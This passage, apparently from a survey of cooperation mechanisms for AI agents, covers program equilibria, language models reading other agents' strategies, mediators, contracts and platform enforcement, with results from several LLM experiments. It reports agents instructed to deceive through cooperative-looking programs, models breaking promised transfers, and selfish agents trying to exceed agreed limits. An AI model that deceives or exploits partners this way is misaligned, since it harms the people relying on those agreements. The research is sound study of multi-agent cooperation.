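Tennenholtz's general result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes it as showing that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Programs can therefore sustain extortion. In the version of game A where agent 2 can sabotage, its program could break the agreement if agent 1's program keeps it, and sabotage otherwise. Agent 1 then gets −4 by keeping the agreement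 and −10 by doing anything else. Sabotage would also hurt agent 2, but its program would carry out the threat anyway.

Exact matching fails on trivial differences. Two agents with slightly different versions of the program break the agreement with each other, although each would have kept it with its own copy. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one agent written in C++ and another in Python. If there are ten equally good versions and each agent picks one at random, they match one time in ten and receive an average payoff of only 0.2 each. A harmless update to one agent's code would also end the cooperation.

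A more tolerant program keeps the agreement if it can prove that the other program will keep it too. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs. But Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler solution in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). With a small probability ε, his program keeps the agreement unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act towards it and does the same. If both agents use this program, each simulation can start another, and the chain would never end if ε were zero. With ε = 0.05, each real run leads to 19 simulations on average. The last run in the chain keeps the agreement, and every earlier run copies the move of the run it simulated, so both agents always keep the agreement. The wording of the code no longer matters, because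 each program responds only to what the other does. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with proof-based programs.

An agent that always breaks the agreement gets 3 against Oesterheld's program with probability ε and 0 otherwise. In game A, no program can get an expected payoff above 2 against Oesterheld's program as long as ε is at most 2/3.

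Oesterheld likens his program to tit for tat, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose every run, real or simulated, gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. An error deep in the chain passes upwards from copy to copy. With ε = 0.05, each agent keeps the agreement only about 66% of the time. With ε = 0.5, the chains are much shorter and the rate rises to 91%, but an agent that always breaks the agreement would now average 1.5, and its partner would lose 2.

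Groups of three or more need a different design. In a group of three, if each program simulates both of the others, it starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. That is more than one when ε is below a half, so the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how deep the simulations go. The programs can then respond to a whole simulated history, as players in a repeated game would, and work out who broke the agreement first. They can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Programs without shared random numbers cannot sustain some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

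Reading code also doesn't protect agents against errors outside the code. If the program decides to send the records and the transfer fails, the partner still gets −4 despite keeping the agreement. Someone must also guarantee that the program an agent shows is the one it will run. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reports that cryptographic methods could at the time prove this for networks about as large as GPT-2, a small early language model, but made them 10 to 20 times slower.

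### Language models as readers

Language models may make such agreements more practical, because they can predict what a program will do without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with every name scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that randomise, which matters here because Oesterheld's program randomises.

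An error rate of 12% would be tolerable in game A. If each agent keeps the agreement only when it judges that the other's program will cooperate, and 12% of these judgements are wrong, each agent averages 1.44. An agent that always breaks the agreement, and does so openly, averages 0.36. Cooperation remains the better policy until about 28% of judgements are wrong. A program that looks cooperative and then breaks the agreement is a bigger threat, because it would average 2.64 if it fooled its partner 88% of the time.

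Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested for this danger by having agents write programs for each other over ten rounds and telling some of them to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted more exploitation but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. All the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2, so the result may not hold when a stronger model writes the deceptive program.

A strategy does not have to be code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested nine strategies written as short documents in plain English. In each encounter, one strategy could share a sum equally or take it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what that strategy would do. All seven conditional strategies outscored "always share", and "always take" came last. The winner shared with exactly those strategies that would share with it. When two such strategies meet, their texts are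 equally consistent with both sharing and both taking, and here the model chose sharing.

An agreement in plain language still works when paraphrased, but a reader can misunderstand it. In Glass's game, a strategy loses about five times as much when another strategy wrongly takes from it as when it wrongly shares, so being easy to understand helps a strategy. The ranking also depends on the mix of strategies, and only one strategy in this mix always took.

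Agents will often know less about each other than this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports prisoner's dilemma experiments in which programs could sustain more cooperation the more they could learn about each other.

### Handing the move to a mediator

A mediator, as introduced by Monderer and Tennenholtz, is a third party that acts for any player who asks it to. Nobody has to delegate, and the players know in advance what the mediator will do in every case. In game A, the mediator could keep the agreement for both agents if both delegate, and break it on behalf of an agent that delegates alone.

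| | Partner delegates | Partner keeps | Partner breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep** | −4, 3 | 2, 2 | −4, 3 |
| **Break** | 0, 0 | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

If its partner delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating too and at most 0 otherwise. In the other two columns, delegating does exactly as well as breaking. "Both break" is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, but delegating now weakly dominates breaking. "Both delegate" is the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. In this game, unlike game C, even a tiny chance that the partner delegates by mistake favours cooperation.

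The mediator also limits the damage from some execution errors. Suppose each agent's request to delegate gets lost 5% of the time, and any agent whose request is lost breaks the agreement by default. Its partner then gets 0 instead of −4, because the mediator can detect that only one agent has delegated. Each agent averages 1.81. If the mediator cooperates only when everyone has delegated, lost requests prevent cooperation more often in larger groups, since all the requests arrive 86% of the time with three members and 60% with ten.

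To do this, a mediator must control the moves themselves. The three parts buyers could upload their records to a service that releases the files only when it has all three. That would prevent a buyer from sending nothing, but a buyer could still upload rubbish unless the service checked the contents. A fault in the service would affect all its clients at once.

### Paying for breaches

A contract can leave the agents to make their own moves and change what those moves are worth. The side payments described earlier do this in game A. If each agent pays its partner M for keeping the agreement, and M is 5 instead of the earlier 2, the game becomes:

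| | Partner keeps | Partner breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 2, 2 | 1, −2 |
| **Break** | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Keeping the agreement is now strictly dominant. The thresholds of 1 and 4 are the same as for fines, but the victim of a breach receives the payment and so ends up with a payoff of 1 instead of −4.

When M is above 4, the contract also removes any need to trust the partner, because an agent should keep the agreement however often its partner fails. When M = 2, an agent should keep the agreement only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its partner will too.

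The payments also shift the loss from slips to the agent that makes them. Suppose agent 1 slips 20% of the time and agent 2 slips 5% of the time. Without payments, agent 1 would average 1.93 and agent 2 only 0.88, because an agent gains by breaking the agreement, even by accident. With M = 5, they average 1.18 and 1.63. Agent 1 now has a reason to become more reliable, which a responder in the bidding mechanism lacked. But if it can't improve, the contract still makes it pay for its slips.

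Someone must be able to establish who broke the agreement and collect the penalty, so an agent whose account could be empty by then may have to pay a deposit first.

### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support any outcome that every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium, so in theory all four are equally good at sustaining cooperation.

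They then compared the mechanisms using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. With mediators and contracts, every agent proposed a design, and the agents voted and then played under the winning design. With repetition, two or three agents played each other for many rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round and agents could see records of earlier play. A score of 0 is the payoff when everybody defects, and a score of 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

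| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, former partners' records too | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The results differed widely between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts scored similarly, at 0.77, 0.83 and 0.84. In the trust game, repetition did best. Contracts gained most of their lead in the average from the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's prices, and from the public goods game. The public goods game had three players and comes closest to a larger coalition. In that game, repetition scored 0.33, mediation 0.47 and contracts 0.88.

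Under the same contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too nice.

Poorly designed mediators explain some of the failures. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89% of the proposed mediators made delegation by everyone an equilibrium, but the share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough, because the other agents would vote for it. Some agents then failed to use the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". This resembles a tremble, but GPT-4o did it deliberately and often enough to matter.

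The last column shows a simulated population in which models that score well become more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. With one, cooperation scored better and became nearly universal. This is encouraging for a market in which users switch to agents that earn more. But only the models' shares of the population changed, not the models themselves, so the result doesn't mean that the original six would learn to cooperate. The simulation also included no model built to exploit the mechanism.

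The comparison covers only particular designs. Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that mediation and contracts may have succeeded because of the voting procedure, and that reputation might do better if agents could agree on how to interpret a record. Each combination of models ran only three times, so the totals are more reliable than the results for any single pairing. Reputation did worse when agents saw more information, although in theory the additional records help them tell a justified punishment from a breach.

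### Broken promises and enforced contracts

Wyse and colleagues used a board game to compare promises with contracts among the same agents. Without a contract, players failed to provide a promised chip 32% of the time on average. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen3-30B. These rates include both planned deviations and execution errors, so they can't be compared directly with the rates of broken announcements in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, where agents could always make the move they had announced.

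On some boards, each player needed exactly two chips from the other. The table gives the share of games on these boards in which both players reached the goal.

| Agreement | Both reach the goal |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Promises plus a contract in natural language | 46% |
| Promises plus a contract in code | 79% |

Both kinds of contract were enforced, so enforcement alone doesn't explain the gap. A language model turned the terms of a coded contract into a list of squares and chips, which the players had to approve. For a natural-language contract, the model instead reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the contract covered the move.

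Under both natural-language and coded contracts, each player agreed to cover about 1.3 squares on average. This wasn't enough to finish, so the players had to make further deals. They proposed fewer than half as many deals under natural-language contracts as under coded ones. When they turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts, compared with 74% under coded ones. The precise list in a coded contract may have made it easier to notice which squares weren't covered.

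Coded contracts also mainly helped the weaker player. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other couldn't, the dependent player's score rose by 68%, while the independent player's score didn't improve significantly. An independent player that understood this would have little reason to sign a contract.

A player who failed to cover a transfer scored zero whether it had planned badly or spent the chip on purpose, which was harsh on honest mistakes. The figures all come from small samples. There were 20 boards of the kind in the table, and every model except GPT-4.1 played only one game per board and type of agreement. Each model also played only against itself, so the results may not carry over to agents from different companies.

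### What a contract can't check

A contract can respond only to what somebody can observe. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that this limit can cause a loss that no contract in the available language removes. Their theorem assumes that, in some situations, no such contract makes an efficient outcome an equilibrium. The loss follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the argument depends on how common those situations are. Huang and colleagues accept that the argument fails if a contract can cover everything relevant.

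The experiments include a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent also chooses how hard to work. A contract can depend on whether an agent cooperates but not on its effort. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, played with different instructions. A score of 100 is the best joint outcome.

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract in natural language | Enforced contract in code |
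|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| None of this kind | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximise the group's total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Selfish agents under an enforced contract usually cooperated, but they put in little effort. More surprisingly, agents with no instruction about whose payoff to pursue (middle row) did about as well under an unenforced contract as under an enforced one. For them, having agreed seems to have been enough. But an owner can undo this with a single instruction that the partner may never see.

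Agents told to maximise the group's total hardly needed a contract, because the instruction changed their payoffs. If both agents in game A cared only about their joint payoff, "both keep" would be worth 4 to each, a breach by one agent −1 and "both break" 0. This is an assurance game, and an agent should keep the agreement if it thinks the probability that its partner will keep it is at least one-sixth. But Huang and colleagues note that a single selfish agent can ruin such a group, so prosocial agents need some way to verify one another.

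Enforcement can also lock in a bad agreement. In a second set of experiments, agents shared a fishing ground for several months and could agree on limits. Coded contracts capped catches at the limit, though selfish agents still tried to exceed it in 28% of rounds. The agents often set the limits too low and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient. When the fish grew back at a predictable rate, groups with coded contracts caught less than groups with none, while groups with unenforced natural-language contracts caught more. Unlike in Wyse and colleagues' game, coded contracts did worse here, because enforcing a poorly chosen limit can do more harm than letting agents ignore it.

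### Does this only move the enforcer?

Conditional programs, mediators and contracts do not make an agreement self-enforcing. All three count as external enforcement, because somebody must run the right program, carry out the mediator's plan or collect the payments.

The new enforcer may also have interests of its own. Sun and colleagues, several of whom work for blockchain organisations, describe how the operators who decide the order of transactions can see other people's trades and insert their own just before or after them. A mediator could take bribes to misreport what an agent's program does. Agents can also feed false information to an honest mediator, and Sun and colleagues cite an incident in which somebody exploited a commitment device, causing a $20 million loss.

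Moving enforcement still has advantages. A service that checks which program is running, or holds a deposit, can do so for thousands of agreements without judging each one on its merits. The agents needn't know each other or expect to meet again. They can also decline to use the service, so it doesn't need power over anyone who hasn't agreed.

Most importantly, the service can have the lasting identity that the agents lack. Suppose a platform enforces the payment M in game A by holding a deposit of M from each agent, and charges a fee for each agreement. New pairs of agents arrive every week. If the platform steals the deposits, it gains 2M per agreement once, but its customers find out and it loses all later fees. At δ = 0.9, the later fees are worth nine times one week's fees, so the platform does at least as well by staying honest if its fee per agreement is at least 2M/9.

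| Payment M | How sure an agent must be of its partner | Lowest fee that keeps the platform honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 97% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.44 |
| 5 | Not at all | 1.11 |

The pair gains 4 by cooperating, so even the highest of these fees leaves it better off. Two agents that will never meet again can then rely on the platform's repeated dealings. But agents that make more errors need larger deposits, which give the platform more to steal, so the agents must pay higher fees to keep it honest.
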